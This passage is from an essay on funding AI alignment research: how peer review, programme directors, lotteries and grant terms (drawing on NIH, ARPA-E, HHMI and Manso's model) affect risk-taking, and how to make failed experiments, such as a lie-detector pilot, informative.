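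Some penalty for risk may be justified, because scientists are often overconfident about their own projects and a sceptical panel may be correcting for that. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore looked for signs that the penalty is too large. They reason that a funder should be most lenient when it knows least about what a project could be worth, as with a newcomer or a new field. On most measures NIH did the opposite, with a larger penalty for new investigators and novel research and a smaller one for members of the National Academy of Sciences. Some of these estimates are imprecise, and for novel research the difference was clear on only two measures, pivoting and standing out.

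They also compared the risky and safe grants that NIH renewed. If panels hold risky work to a higher standard, the risky grants they renew should do better than the safe ones. Later patents did cite papers from the risky grants more often, but on the extreme-outcomes measure this result reversed after they controlled for productivity in the first cycle. The evidence that the penalty for risk is too large is reasonable, but weaker than the evidence that a penalty exists.

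### What an average hides

Averaging reviewers' scores can work against risky proposals even if no reviewer minds risk. Suppose three reviewers score two alignment proposals from 1 to 5. One proposal is to refine a standard method of feedback training, and the other is to test whether language models share an internal signature of lying.

| | Refining feedback training | Testing for a signature of lying |
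|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Mean score | 3 | 3 |
| Highest score | 3 | 5 |

The proposals tie on mean score, and the funder would choose the feedback project if one reviewer raised its score to a 4. The lying project wins if the funder ranks proposals by champion, meaning the highest score any reviewer gave, and it would win even if both of the other reviewers had given it a 1.

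Suppose the two projects cost the same, but the feedback project would be worth $10 million to the funder, while the lying project would be worth $60 million if its champion is right and nothing otherwise. The funder should then prefer the lying project if the champion has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. The mean score doesn't reflect this because it gives a rise from 3 to 5 the same weight as a fall from 3 to 1, although the funder has far more to gain from a success than to lose from a failure.

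A project that divides experts is also more likely to teach somebody something if it fails. The $1 million pilot from the previous section is right 80% of the time. It comes before a $20 million programme that is worth funding if its chance of success is above one in three. Suppose the champion thinks the approach has a 60% chance of working and the critic thinks it has a 20% chance. A negative result should lower the champion's estimate to 27%, and a positive one should raise the critic's to 50%. Either result should change one expert's mind about whether to fund the programme.

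This works only if the reviewers disagree about whether the approach will succeed, so a funder has to read the reasons for a split as well as measure its size. If the critic thinks a lie detector would be useless even if it worked, no pilot will settle the argument. If the critic gave a 1 because the proposed test can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, the funder should have the team fix the test before it pays for anything.

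Scientists seem more comfortable with disagreement than the agencies that fund them. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between proposals with different sets of reviewer scores. According to an abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*, the researchers preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed, and those who knew the subject best had the strongest preference. This preference weakened as the budget got tighter but did not disappear. Applying these preferences to NIH's process would change the funding decision for about one project in ten.

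### Leaving the choice to one person

Some agencies let a proposal's champion decide whether to fund it. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works at DARPA, the US defence research agency, where about 100 programme managers oversee roughly $3 billion a year. They come from universities, companies or elsewhere in government, stay for three to five years, and can fund a project without outside review. ARPA-E, the energy agency modelled on DARPA, faces more political scrutiny and collects outside reviews, but its programme directors can disregard them. The agency's head formally approves each choice and nearly always follows the programme director's recommendation.

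Because ARPA-E has both the reviewers' scores and the directors' choices, researchers can compare the projects it funded with those a panel would have funded. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, did this for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. If a director had funded nine projects in a programme, for example, Goldstein and Kearney treated the nine proposals with the highest scores as the panel's choice. Of the 165 projects that ARPA-E had completed by the end of 2015, 55% would have been rejected if proposals were ranked by their mean score, and 47% would have been rejected even if they were ranked by their highest score.

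The directors took the reviewers' scores into account. If they had ignored them, about 69% of the projects would have fallen below the line. An extra point on the mean score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points. Among proposals with the same mean, those with more spread were more likely to win, although this effect was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. The effect of having a champion was more robust. Each extra point on the highest score raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while the lowest score made no detectable difference. Apparently, the directors were willing to overlook a critic if another reviewer was enthusiastic, but were not looking for controversy as such.

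Directors also paid attention to what reviewers wrote. Among proposals with the same mean score, they were more likely to fund those that reviewers called "creative", though only 2% of reviews used the word. Selection was related to reviewers' ratings of scientific merit and potential impact, but had little or no relationship with their ratings of the team's qualifications.

Several directors said they wanted a range of technical approaches in each programme. An outside reviewer can't easily arrange this, since the typical reviewer saw only six proposals. A programme director who has already funded nine lie detectors that depend on lying having a common signature can turn down a tenth, however well it scores, and fund a project that doesn't depend on one.

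Staff who are allowed to overrule reviewers don't always do so. Programme officers at the US National Science Foundation can make small exploratory awards, called EAGER grants, outside normal peer review. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better science funding, reports that they made fewer of these awards in 2021 than in any year since the scheme was fully running in 2010, and that officials have described programme officers as nervous about using it. At ARPA-E, the share of projects that directors chose against the score ranking varied from about 30% in some programmes to 91% in another, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

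### How the overruled projects turned out

The projects that reviewers had scored poorly did about as well as the others. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each of the 165 projects had produced a publication, a patent application or some sign of commercial interest, such as private investment. They made 15 comparisons and found two differences. Projects that had received an unusually low score from at least one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any output. One or two such differences in that many comparisons could easily be chance.

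The estimates are rough, however. The data are compatible with low-scoring projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to produce a publication. Goldstein and Kearney also had no results for the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected, so they can't say whether the directors chose better than a panel would have.

Their measures cover only the first few years of projects meant to change the energy system over decades. A low-scoring project that eventually transforms how people store electricity might have produced only one patent application by 2015. The National Academies point out that the directors' choices may eventually produce both more big winners and more complete failures, with the same average. The measures also don't distinguish a team that conclusively disproved an idea from one that botched its experiment, since each could have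 published one paper.

There is also evidence that overruling reviewers has a downside. The National Academies cite Li and Agha's study of NIH grants, in which projects with a review score one standard deviation worse received 15% fewer citations and led to 14% fewer patents. They also cite a hiring study in which managers who overruled a test score to hire someone ended up with employees who left sooner. ARPA-E's approach of collecting reviews and letting one person weigh them looks better than ignoring reviewers or obeying them.

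ARPA-E's approach may not transfer to all alignment research. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits fields with a clear mission and measurable goals. They doubt that it would suit research on understanding the human brain, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand it. Reverse-engineering a whole neural network has much the same problem. A programme on tamper-resistant safeguards would fit better, because its director could set a target for how much further training a safeguard must withstand. They also suspect that discretion in choosing projects works less well without close management afterwards, and ARPA-E's directors could end a badly chosen project early.

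### How alignment funders choose

Coefficient Giving is the closest to the ARPA model. It says it has moved decisions towards the staff who know most about each grant. A typical grant needs only one approval besides the investigator's, so a champion has to persuade one colleague instead of a majority. Coefficient Giving also names the grantmakers behind some of its largest grants, so people in the field can see whose judgement it relied on. For example, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended the $70 million for Redwood Research.

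The Survival and Flourishing Fund can give money to an application that one recommender strongly favors, even if the others would give it nothing. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders assessed applications for Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money. Each recommender states how much good an additional dollar to each application would do, and Tallinn states how much he wants to rely on each recommender. A program then simulates handing out the money in small steps. At each step, one recommender gives to the application he or she values most at that point.

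The fund split its twelve recommenders into a Main Track of six people and two specialised tracks of three each. It also added an artificial thirteenth recommender, whose preferences were the average of everyone's and which accounted for only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million total. About a third of the 88 published recommendations came from a single track, with nothing from the average recommender. One of them was $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, all from the three people on the Freedom Track. AI Safety Camp didn't necessarily score poorly on average, because an application becomes less attractive to the other recommenders once a strong supporter has funded it. But a fund that ranked applications by average score would probably have made quite different choices.

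Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round usually have to persuade one of the fund's "speculators" first. These are trusted people who can approve a small grant quickly. The fund says more than 95% of the applications it assessed in the past came this way. A recommender can also add an application directly, though this is rare.

The Alignment Project is closer to a conventional panel, with outside reviewers and a moderation board. If the board averages scores, the lying project in the example above will tie with the feedback project. If it asks the enthusiast and the critic to debate the proposal, its decision may be closer to an ARPA-E director's. The UK AI Security Institute also has expert advisers who guide the programme's research focus. They have very different ideas about what will work, and include Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Shafi Goldwasser, a theoretical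 computer scientist who wants provable guarantees. These advisers could champion many kinds of proposal, but only if one of them can get a project funded despite the others' doubts.

### Lotteries

Some reformers would rather use a partial lottery than rely on a champion. Reviewers remove the weak proposals, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. This makes sense if reviewers can recognise poor work but can't rank good work reliably. It also prevents favouritism in the final choice and lets the funder fairly compare winners with similar applicants who lost.

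Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, thinks improving unreliable reviews is just as legitimate a response as using a lottery. A lottery also poorly serves a funder who wants exploratory bets. If reviewers set the quality threshold by average score, divisive proposals may never reach the draw, and those that do have no better chance than safe ones. The draw could also select ten projects that depend on the same assumption. A lottery is most useful for breaking ties between proposals that nobody can tell apart, for instance in a programme of many small grants.

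### Favouritism, conflicts and blind spots

Defenders of peer review often say that it resists corruption. A single decision-maker can fund friends, and years may pass before anyone notices. Panels have this problem too, and critics have for decades accused them of being old boys' networks, but a biased panellist has to persuade the others. ARPA-E has some protection against favouritism. If a director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director handles the review and manages the project. Directors also defend their plans in front of colleagues, and the agency encourages those colleagues to attack the plans.

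A director whose term ends after three years has no need to build up a record of safe choices. But Azoulay and colleagues warn that a programme's failure may not affect the director's next job, so bad judgement can go unpunished.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in alignment research because the field is small. Two of the six people on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Track in 2025 lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for which the fund recommended $1.6 million. All but $46,000 of that came from the Freedom Track, on which neither of them sat, and the fund has had rules on conflicts in earlier rounds. But it publishes amounts by track and not by person, and three of the twelve recommenders are anonymous, so outsiders can't check who supported each grant. Yoshua Bengio advises the Alignment Project, and his nonprofit LawZero has a grant from it, though as an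 adviser on research focus he may have had no say in that grant. If funders excluded everyone with a stake in the outcome, they would lose many of the people best able to judge a proposal, so it is more realistic to publish who supported each grant and what connection they had to it.

An honest and well-informed director can still be wrong about a whole line of research, and that problem needs a different remedy. Adding people to a panel makes the problem worse for unusual ideas. Suppose a strange but good idea has a 20% chance of convincing any one grantmaker, and a bad idea has a 5% chance. The funder could give the decision to one grantmaker, to a panel of five that decides by majority, or to five grantmakers who can each approve a project alone.

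| | One grantmaker | Majority of five | Any one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding the good idea | 20% | 6% | 67% |
| Chance of funding a given bad idea | 5% | 0.1% | 23% |

Suppose there are ten bad ideas for every good one, each project costs $1 million, and the good idea is worth $60 million. The five separate grantmakers will fund about three projects, most of them bad, and on average gain $37 million. The panel will usually fund nothing, and its average gain will be about $3 million. But if the good idea is worth only $3 million, the five grantmakers lose about $900,000 on average and the panel makes a small profit. Letting grantmakers decide individually is therefore a good way to find rare projects of great value, but it wastes money when the projects are routine.

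The 67% also assumes that the five judge independently, but people who trained together and read the same arguments may not. ARPA-E recruits its directors mainly by word of mouth, and when the National Academies examined the careers of 32 of them, 29 were men. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders every round, so an applicant who fails once may be judged by different people the next time. So much of the field's money comes from Coefficient Giving that an idea all its grantmakers overlook may have few other sources of funding.

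## How long and how forgiving a grant should be

A funder can choose a risky proposal and still get low-risk work, because the researcher decides what to do each day and the terms of the grant may reward caution. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant anyway, and Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

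In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story but suspect it is not typical. Capecchi later wrote that NIH would have cut off his funding if he hadn't produced strong data in time. A more cautious researcher would have taken the reviewers' advice and kept the grant.

### Manso's two-period model

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out how to pay a researcher to explore when the funder can see the results but not how they came about. The model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the researcher can use a known method, try a new one or do very little. The funder can influence that choice only through what it promises to pay after each result.

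Suppose each period is a year and the known method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is bad and succeeds 10% of the time. A first attempt with the new method succeeds 42% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), less often than the known method. But a success makes it 86% likely that the new method is good, so a second attempt has a 79% chance of succeeding. After a failure, the researcher can go back to the known method.

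| Plan | Expected successes, year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known method in both years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| New method first, kept only after a success | 0.42 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Known method, but the grant ends after a failure | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| New method, but the grant ends after a failure | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The funder should want the researcher to try the new method first because it has the higher expected value over two years (1.04 versus 1.00). A researcher whose pay depends on the first year's result will refuse, because trying the new method cuts the chance of being paid from 50% to 42%. Ending the grant after a failed first year also removes the reason to explore. Researchers who explore fail more often in the first year and so lose the second year more often, which leaves both plans with an expected value of 0.75. A researcher who also cares about keeping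 the job will then choose the known method.

Manso's best contract for exploration pays nothing for a first-year success, because the known method is the surest way to get one. It pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure. A researcher who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, although each succeeds once.

The contract can include a bonus for early failure if that is a better sign of exploration than two successes. In the example, two successes are the better sign, so the funder should pay for those. An explorer is 1.32 times as likely as a cautious researcher to succeed twice (33% against 25%), but only 1.16 times as likely to fail in the first year (58% against 50%). Now suppose the known method succeeds 80% of the time, and the new one has a 70% chance of always working and otherwise never works. Exploring is still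 slightly better, with 1.64 expected successes against 1.60. But an explorer is now 1.5 times as likely to fail in the first year and only 1.09 times as likely to succeed twice. If the researcher would otherwise play safe, paying for early failure is the cheaper way to encourage exploration. The funder also has to pay for two successes, or the researcher could collect the bonus by doing nothing.

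The researcher has to believe these promises before starting. The funder may do better by dropping the researcher after a failed first year, and a researcher who expects this will stick to the known method. A series of one-year contracts works well for the known method, but Manso shows that it makes exploration more expensive and sometimes impossible, because rewarding success within the year favours the known method while rewarding failure encourages idleness.

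Announcing a tolerance for failure may not be enough. Manso gives the example of Bank of America, which chose 25 branches to test new services and told the team in charge to aim for a 30% failure rate. Only 10% of the team's experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to win over the rest of the bank, which would not accept them if they failed too often.

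Manso's argument still allows funders to end support in some cases. The threat of termination discourages researchers from slacking, but it also discourages them from exploring. It therefore helps when slacking is the main danger. When the main danger is that researchers will play safe, the funder should sometimes keep them even if replacing them looks more efficient. Playing safe is probably the greater danger with established alignment researchers, many of whom could earn more at an AI company. A funder can be less confident of this with people whose work it has never seen.

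In the model, a failure-tolerant grant continues to fund the researcher after the new method fails, but the researcher abandons that method immediately. To do so, the researcher has to know that it failed. A researcher who can't tell whether the first year succeeded has to choose both years' methods in advance, and trying the new method once is then worth only 0.92. Alignment researchers often can't tell whether their work has succeeded, so a long grant may do little good unless somebody competent looks at the work along the way.

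More time makes exploration more attractive. Each year after the second adds 0.12 successes to the advantage of trying the new method first. Over five years, the total is 2.90 successes if the new method is tried first and 2.50 if it isn't. The new method is worth trying over five years if it has at least a 24% chance of being good, compared with 37% over two years.

### A lemonade stand in the laboratory

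Manso cites evidence that start-ups are more innovative when their investors tolerate failure, but this may be because founders with bold plans seek out tolerant investors. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to contracts.

Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy for the business district and admitted to never having tried anywhere else. The school was the best location, but children there wanted a different product, so anyone who moved there without changing the lemonade or the price would do worse at first.

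| Contract | Share of first 10 rounds spent away from the business district | Participants who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the experiment ends after round 10 if profits are low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a payment to anyone whose experiment ends early | 59% | 65% |

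People who earned nothing until the second half also made the highest average profits, even though they were paid the least overall. They made 111 francs a round in the experiment's currency, compared with 102 for those on a fixed wage and 96 for those who shared profits throughout.

The fixed-wage group could explore without losing pay, but they explored less carefully than the group on the exploration contract. Only 55% of them kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% on the exploration contract, and they spent about a quarter less time on each decision. A long grant with no serious review at the end is more like the fixed wage than like Manso's contract.

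The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit. Participants had to earn 800 francs in the first ten rounds to continue, and they could do so by following the previous manager's advice. Ederer and Manso point out that the harm depends on this threshold. An alignment funder would probably create the same problem by setting a six-month milestone that a refinement of feedback training could easily meet but an untested approach could not.

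The evidence that severance pay helps is weaker. The 45% and 65% in the table leave out people whose experiment ended early, which happened more often in the group with severance pay (27% against 18%). When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after round ten, the payment no longer had a statistically significant effect.

The session took about an hour, and participants earned $24 on average. The designers also knew that a better location existed, while an alignment researcher may search for years for a method that doesn't exist. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as under way in March 2026.

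### Scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

HHMI gives its investigators something close to Manso's contract. In the 1990s it appointed most of them for five years and let them change projects whenever they liked. For their review, they submitted their five best papers and a short plan, then defended their work before a panel of eminent scientists. If HHMI did not renew an investigator, it provided two more years of funding while they looked for other support. By contrast, NIH's R01 grants funded a defined project, usually for three to five years, and researchers got little feedback between reviews.

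Azoulay and colleagues checked whether HHMI was as patient as it claimed. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review, and an investigator's publications made no detectable difference to the decision. At the second review it ended 28.3% of those that remained, and each additional paper in the top 1% by citations raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points, twice as much as an additional paper of any kind. HHMI was therefore patient at first and fairly demanding later, and about four in ten investigators had lost their appointments after two reviews.

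To test whether these terms changed the science, Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but relied mainly on NIH funding. The HHMI investigators were more accomplished to begin with, averaging 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

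Azoulay and colleagues tried to correct for this in two steps. First, they estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their record, gave more weight to prize winners who looked like plausible candidates, and left out 49 people who had no good match in the other group. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of fixed traits, such as talent, that make some scientists more productive than others.

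| Papers | HHMI effect with weighting | HHMI effect without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39% more | 19% more |
| Top 25% by citations | 31% more | 24% more |
| Top 5% | 55% more | 34% more |
| Top 1% | About 96% more | 44% more |

HHMI investigators pulled ahead of the prize winners only after four to five years. For the first three years after the appointments, the two groups published at similar rates, and the prize winners may have produced slightly more highly cited papers. Some of the investigators Azoulay and colleagues interviewed had begun new projects at once, for instance by switching from yeast to mice, but others had waited until HHMI renewed their appointments before trying anything very different.

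The investigators also had 35% more flops, meaning papers with a worse citation ranking than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the investigators took more risks, because if HHMI had merely picked the best scientists, they should have had fewer flops. But scientists who publish more papers will have more flops even if they take no extra risks. In a weighted comparison that did not account for changes over time, HHMI investigators published about 25% more papers and had 31% to 37% more flops, so the share of their papers that flopped was only slightly higher. Before any adjustment, scientists in both groups averaged about 3.5 flops.

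Other evidence also suggests that HHMI investigators explored more. Their later papers overlapped in subject with their earlier ones about 10% less than the prize winners' did. NIH panels also gave the investigators' grant applications worse scores. This may be because the panels penalise risky work, as the evidence on renewals suggests, but scientists with secure HHMI money may also have put less effort into those applications.

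### Picking stars or helping them

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, doubts that the study shows what HHMI's terms achieved. HHMI's judges read candidates' papers and considered their plans in detail, while Azoulay and colleagues predicted the judges' choices from publication counts, funding and a few personal details. Their model explained only about 16% of the variation in who was appointed. Ricón compares the prize winners to investment funds with excellent five-year records. Some of the managers are skilled and others were lucky, and the lucky ones will do worse afterwards. If the judges could recognise skill that doesn't show up in the data, HHMI investigators would have outperformed the prize winners whatever the terms of their grants.

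The four-to-five-year delay is some evidence against this explanation. If HHMI had simply picked better scientists, the gap would probably have started to open immediately. But Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the delay doesn't rule out the possibility that the judges could spot people who were about to do something original.

Ricón also trusts the 44% estimate for top papers more than the 96% estimate, because he thinks the weighted method is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments. Azoulay and colleagues argue the opposite, since the weighting is meant to compare scientists whose output was changing in similar ways. They have the better argument, but the 96% estimate is not very secure, because a reasonable alternative method halves it. Even with the weighting, the data are compatible with anything from 23% more top papers to about three times as many.

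HHMI investigators also had more money. Nintil puts HHMI's support at about $1 million a year per investigator, while the average R01 in 2007 paid $225,000 a year in direct costs. Azoulay and colleagues concede that HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar, but argue that papers per dollar is a poor measure of what a funder gets if truly original ideas are scarce.

That reply is more persuasive in alignment research than in biomedicine. Coefficient Giving says alignment research has more promising projects than people to work on them. A funder with plenty of money and few good researchers should care more about output per researcher than output per dollar. But if HHMI's results came mainly from larger budgets, an alignment funder could copy its long appointments and lenient first review and gain very little.

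The evidence is also old. The investigators began their appointments more than 30 years ago, and the study's description of NIH relies partly on even older grants. Ricón found that fewer than 10% of R01s ran for three years or less, though the study treats three years as typical. Universities nominated HHMI candidates in the 1990s, but scientists now apply directly, so people who already want to explore can more easily seek out the programme.

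Azoulay and colleagues don't recommend that NIH copy HHMI. They studied exceptional scientists, and the same freedom might do less for others. HHMI's feedback also takes up a lot of eminent reviewers' time, so its quality could suffer in a larger programme. Alignment funders are already short of people to assess grants, so they would run into this problem quickly.

### The Pioneer Award

NIH has its own award for people with unusual ideas, the Director's Pioneer Award. It pays about $700,000 a year for up to five years, and applicants submit a short description of a research programme instead of a detailed plan. According to Nintil, which summarises the official evaluations, NIH compared 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with HHMI investigators, ordinary R01 holders, R01 holders with similar records, and finalists who narrowly missed the award. NIH counted citations and also had 94 experts rate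 1,923 papers.

Overall, the Pioneers did about as well as the HHMI investigators. Finalists came next, followed by R01 holders with similar records and then ordinary R01 holders. In the expert ratings, the 25th percentile of the Pioneers' work was about level with the 75th percentile of the matched R01 holders' work.

The award looked much less impressive per dollar. The Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers, while the same money spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more total citations. The Pioneers' best papers drew more citations than the best papers from the random R01s, but so did the best papers by R01 holders with records similar to the Pioneers'. A funder that wants a few exceptional results may still prefer the award, but it shouldn't expect more research for its money.

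Even the finalists, who should be the best comparison because they came so close to winning, had slightly weaker records than the winners from the start. Like the HHMI study, the evaluation therefore can't establish how much of the winners' success came from the terms of their funding.

An earlier evaluation asked 21 Pioneers what had become of their projects. Seven had changed direction and six thought their project had failed. That is a low failure rate for an award meant for risky ideas, since a funder practising hits-based giving might expect nine out of ten projects to fail. About 80% of the applicants NIH turned down still pursued their ideas at least in part, with other grants or without any. An alignment funder should ask what an applicant will do without the money, because its grant may only speed up work that would have happened anyway.

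HHMI investigators could usually expect more than a decade of support, while the Pioneers were funded for at most five years. If the two groups did about equally well, a funder with little time may be able to get much of the benefit without such a long commitment. But the HHMI investigators were younger and did more work that needed difficult or unproven techniques, so the groups may have been good at different things.

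### Funding people or projects

Both programmes are famous examples of funding "people, not projects". At the extremes, a funder either pays for a specific project and stops if the team misses its milestones, or supports a scientist for life and never asks what he or she is doing. Ricón points out that no major funder does either. NIH panels notice who is applying, and HHMI's judges consider what a candidate plans to do. His rough guess is that NIH is 80% about projects and HHMI 70% about people.

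The difference between funding a project and funding a team matters most when an idea fails. Suppose a team finds after four months that language models have no common signature of lying. If it has a two-year project grant to build lie detectors, it must ask permission to do something else or spend another 20 months on a hopeless plan. If the funder backed the team, it can start on a new approach right away. The team also has less reason to hide the result, because its salaries don't depend on the idea.

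Funding people makes it harder to assemble a varied portfolio. A programme director who has chosen ten projects with different assumptions can't stop five of the teams from moving to the same fashionable topic. Funding people can also concentrate money on those who already have good reputations. Canada's main health research agency spent about a sixth of its budget on seven-year grants to people, then ended them because of inequalities between men and women, between fields and between institutions. Ricón found no analysis of whether the grants had produced better science.

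Vilkkumaa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Manso. In their mathematical model, which Ricón describes, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly ending those that don't look promising. ARPA-E, which readily ends projects early, is closer to this approach. Ricón objects that the model assumes a fixed supply of projects. In practice, researchers propose what they expect a funder to support, so a funder known for ending projects quickly may never hear about ideas that need time.

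The two approaches are compatible if the funder ends failed projects but keeps supporting the researchers, as in Manso's model. This costs more than cutting off the team, and it only makes sense if the team is good enough to deserve a second attempt.

### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, its largest ever for AI safety, has some of the features of Manso's contract. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on hiring and computing power, so Resolution could spend a year on proofs that don't work and still qualify for the full amount, but it might lose part of the money if it couldn't recruit. A condition on recruitment doesn't push researchers towards safe problems the way a condition on early results would.

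The grant is also closer to funding people than funding projects. Resolution plans to run several related lines of research at once, so a team whose approach fails can move to another line. A small part of the guaranteed $108 million is set aside for Resolution to give away, some of it to alignment researchers elsewhere.

Any reward for later success will have to come from future grants. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, and Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has demonstrated success with research partly automated by AI. That plan could conflict with its aim of finding obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Resolution would count a proof that a popular method can't work as a success, but new donors may be more excited by a method that works. Its leaders will then have a reason to emphasise positive results just before they ask for money.

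Coefficient Giving could weaken that incentive by saying now that it would renew the grant for a well-supported obstacle as readily as for a promising method. A proof that an approach can't work is a result, so renewing on that basis would not reward failure in Manso's sense. The researchers who need failure tolerance are those who spend a year looking for a method or an obstacle and find neither.

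Neither organisation says in its announcement how many years the funding should last or what happens to the staff if Coefficient Giving doesn't renew it. HHMI's two-year wind-down protected scientists who would otherwise have had to close their laboratories. Resolution's researchers probably need less protection, because AI companies are eager to hire people with their skills. Those outside jobs work like the severance payment in the lemonade experiment, but they also make it easier to leave halfway through a difficult project.

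### If there are only a few years left

The delay in the HHMI study is a serious problem for a funder who expects transformative AI soon. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that AI advances too far for further alignment research to help. The chance of still having time is 41% after four years and 33% after five, so a benefit that takes as long to appear as HHMI's would lose around two-thirds of its expected value.

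Manso's model supports a similar warning. In the two-year example, trying the new method lowers expected successes by 0.08 in the first year and raises them by 0.12 in the second. If the chance that the second year comes too late is above one in three, the researcher should use the known method from the start. A funder who is nearly certain that only one period remains has no reason to pay for exploration, unless the new method is already expected to do better or someone else can use what the researcher learns.

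A period in the model is the time a researcher needs to find out whether a method works, which isn't necessarily a year. HHMI investigators often had to learn new techniques, and biological experiments can be slow. Many alignment experiments take days or weeks, and AI agents can now run some of them. If a team needs three months to test an idea, a 15-month grant gives it five periods, enough to make the new method in the example worth trying if it has a 24% chance of being good. A funder should therefore set a grant's length by how many attempts it allows.

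This doesn't help with research that gives no clear answer for years, such as a new mathematical theory of how AI systems form goals. Shortening the grant won't produce results sooner, and will probably push the researchers towards smaller questions. A funder should support such work only if the chance that transformative AI is still years away is large enough to justify the cost. Coefficient Giving has one team planning for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates. Long grants that allow for slow progress suit those other teams better.

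A grant can also be short and forgiving. HHMI's two-year wind-down was 40% as long as a typical first appointment, and the equivalent for an 18-month grant would be about seven months. Reviewers could give the researchers detailed advice after six months without being able to end their support. The funder should promise this at the outset, since some HHMI investigators waited until their first renewal before they took a real risk, and an alignment researcher may not have five years to find out whether a funder will keep its word.

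## Grant conditions that make failure informative and public

Researchers who know they will keep their funding after a failure have less reason to disguise it. But even an honest report can leave readers unable to tell whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was bad, and by then it is usually too late to find out. For the most part, the funder and the team have to decide before the work starts how to tell the two apart.

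### What to agree before the first experiment

Before the $1 million lie detector pilot begins, the team should write down what it expects, for instance that the detector will correctly sort 85% of a model's statements into lies and honest answers. It should also name a score that would count against the idea. A score of 75% would miss the prediction but might still justify more work, so the team could agree to count only a score below 65% against the idea and treat anything between 65% and 85% as inconclusive.

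Without these numbers, a team can nearly always find something to call a success. A language model has dozens of layers, and the team could try the detector on each. If it tries 20 and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the layers are independent. Writing the paper as though the layer that passed had been the target all along is called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning researchers rarely state a hypothesis beforehand and aren't expected to, which makes it easier to leave out negative results.

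The team also needs a positive control, a test on a case where the method is known to work. It could train one model to produce a distinctive internal pattern whenever it lies, then check that the detector finds it. If the detector misses the planted pattern, its failure to find one in ordinary models is no evidence that they lack one. The planted pattern has to be fairly faint, because even a badly broken detector would find an obvious one.

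A positive control can be worth a lot of money. In the earlier calculation, a 30% chance of a botched experiment made the pilot worthless. Suppose a positive control catches two-thirds of the botched pilots and never rejects a sound one. The likelihood ratio for the remaining pilots rises from just under 2 to 2.75, so a failure lowers the chance that the approach works to 27% and the funder stops. The pilot is then worth $1.8 million before subtracting its cost.

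The detector should also have to beat a strong, simple baseline, such as a program that checks only the model's written answers for evasive wording. If that program also scores 85%, reading the model's internal activity has added nothing. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) cites a finding from a neighbouring field that 79% of papers claiming to beat standard methods used weak baselines.

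An unfair comparison can also make an idea look worse than it is. The same paper describes a deepfake detector that analyses frequency patterns in compressed video. The detector seemed to do worse than its competitor until the researchers changed its training to match. The frequency analysis then made no detectable difference.

An idea should get a fair test, which depends partly on the amount of data. If a detector scores 50% on 50 statements, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so its true accuracy could be over 60%. With 1,000 statements, the margin is 3 points. The team should also spend as much time adjusting the detector as the baseline. It should keep the code, the data and a log of every run, including abandoned ones, so that others can look for mistakes the team missed.

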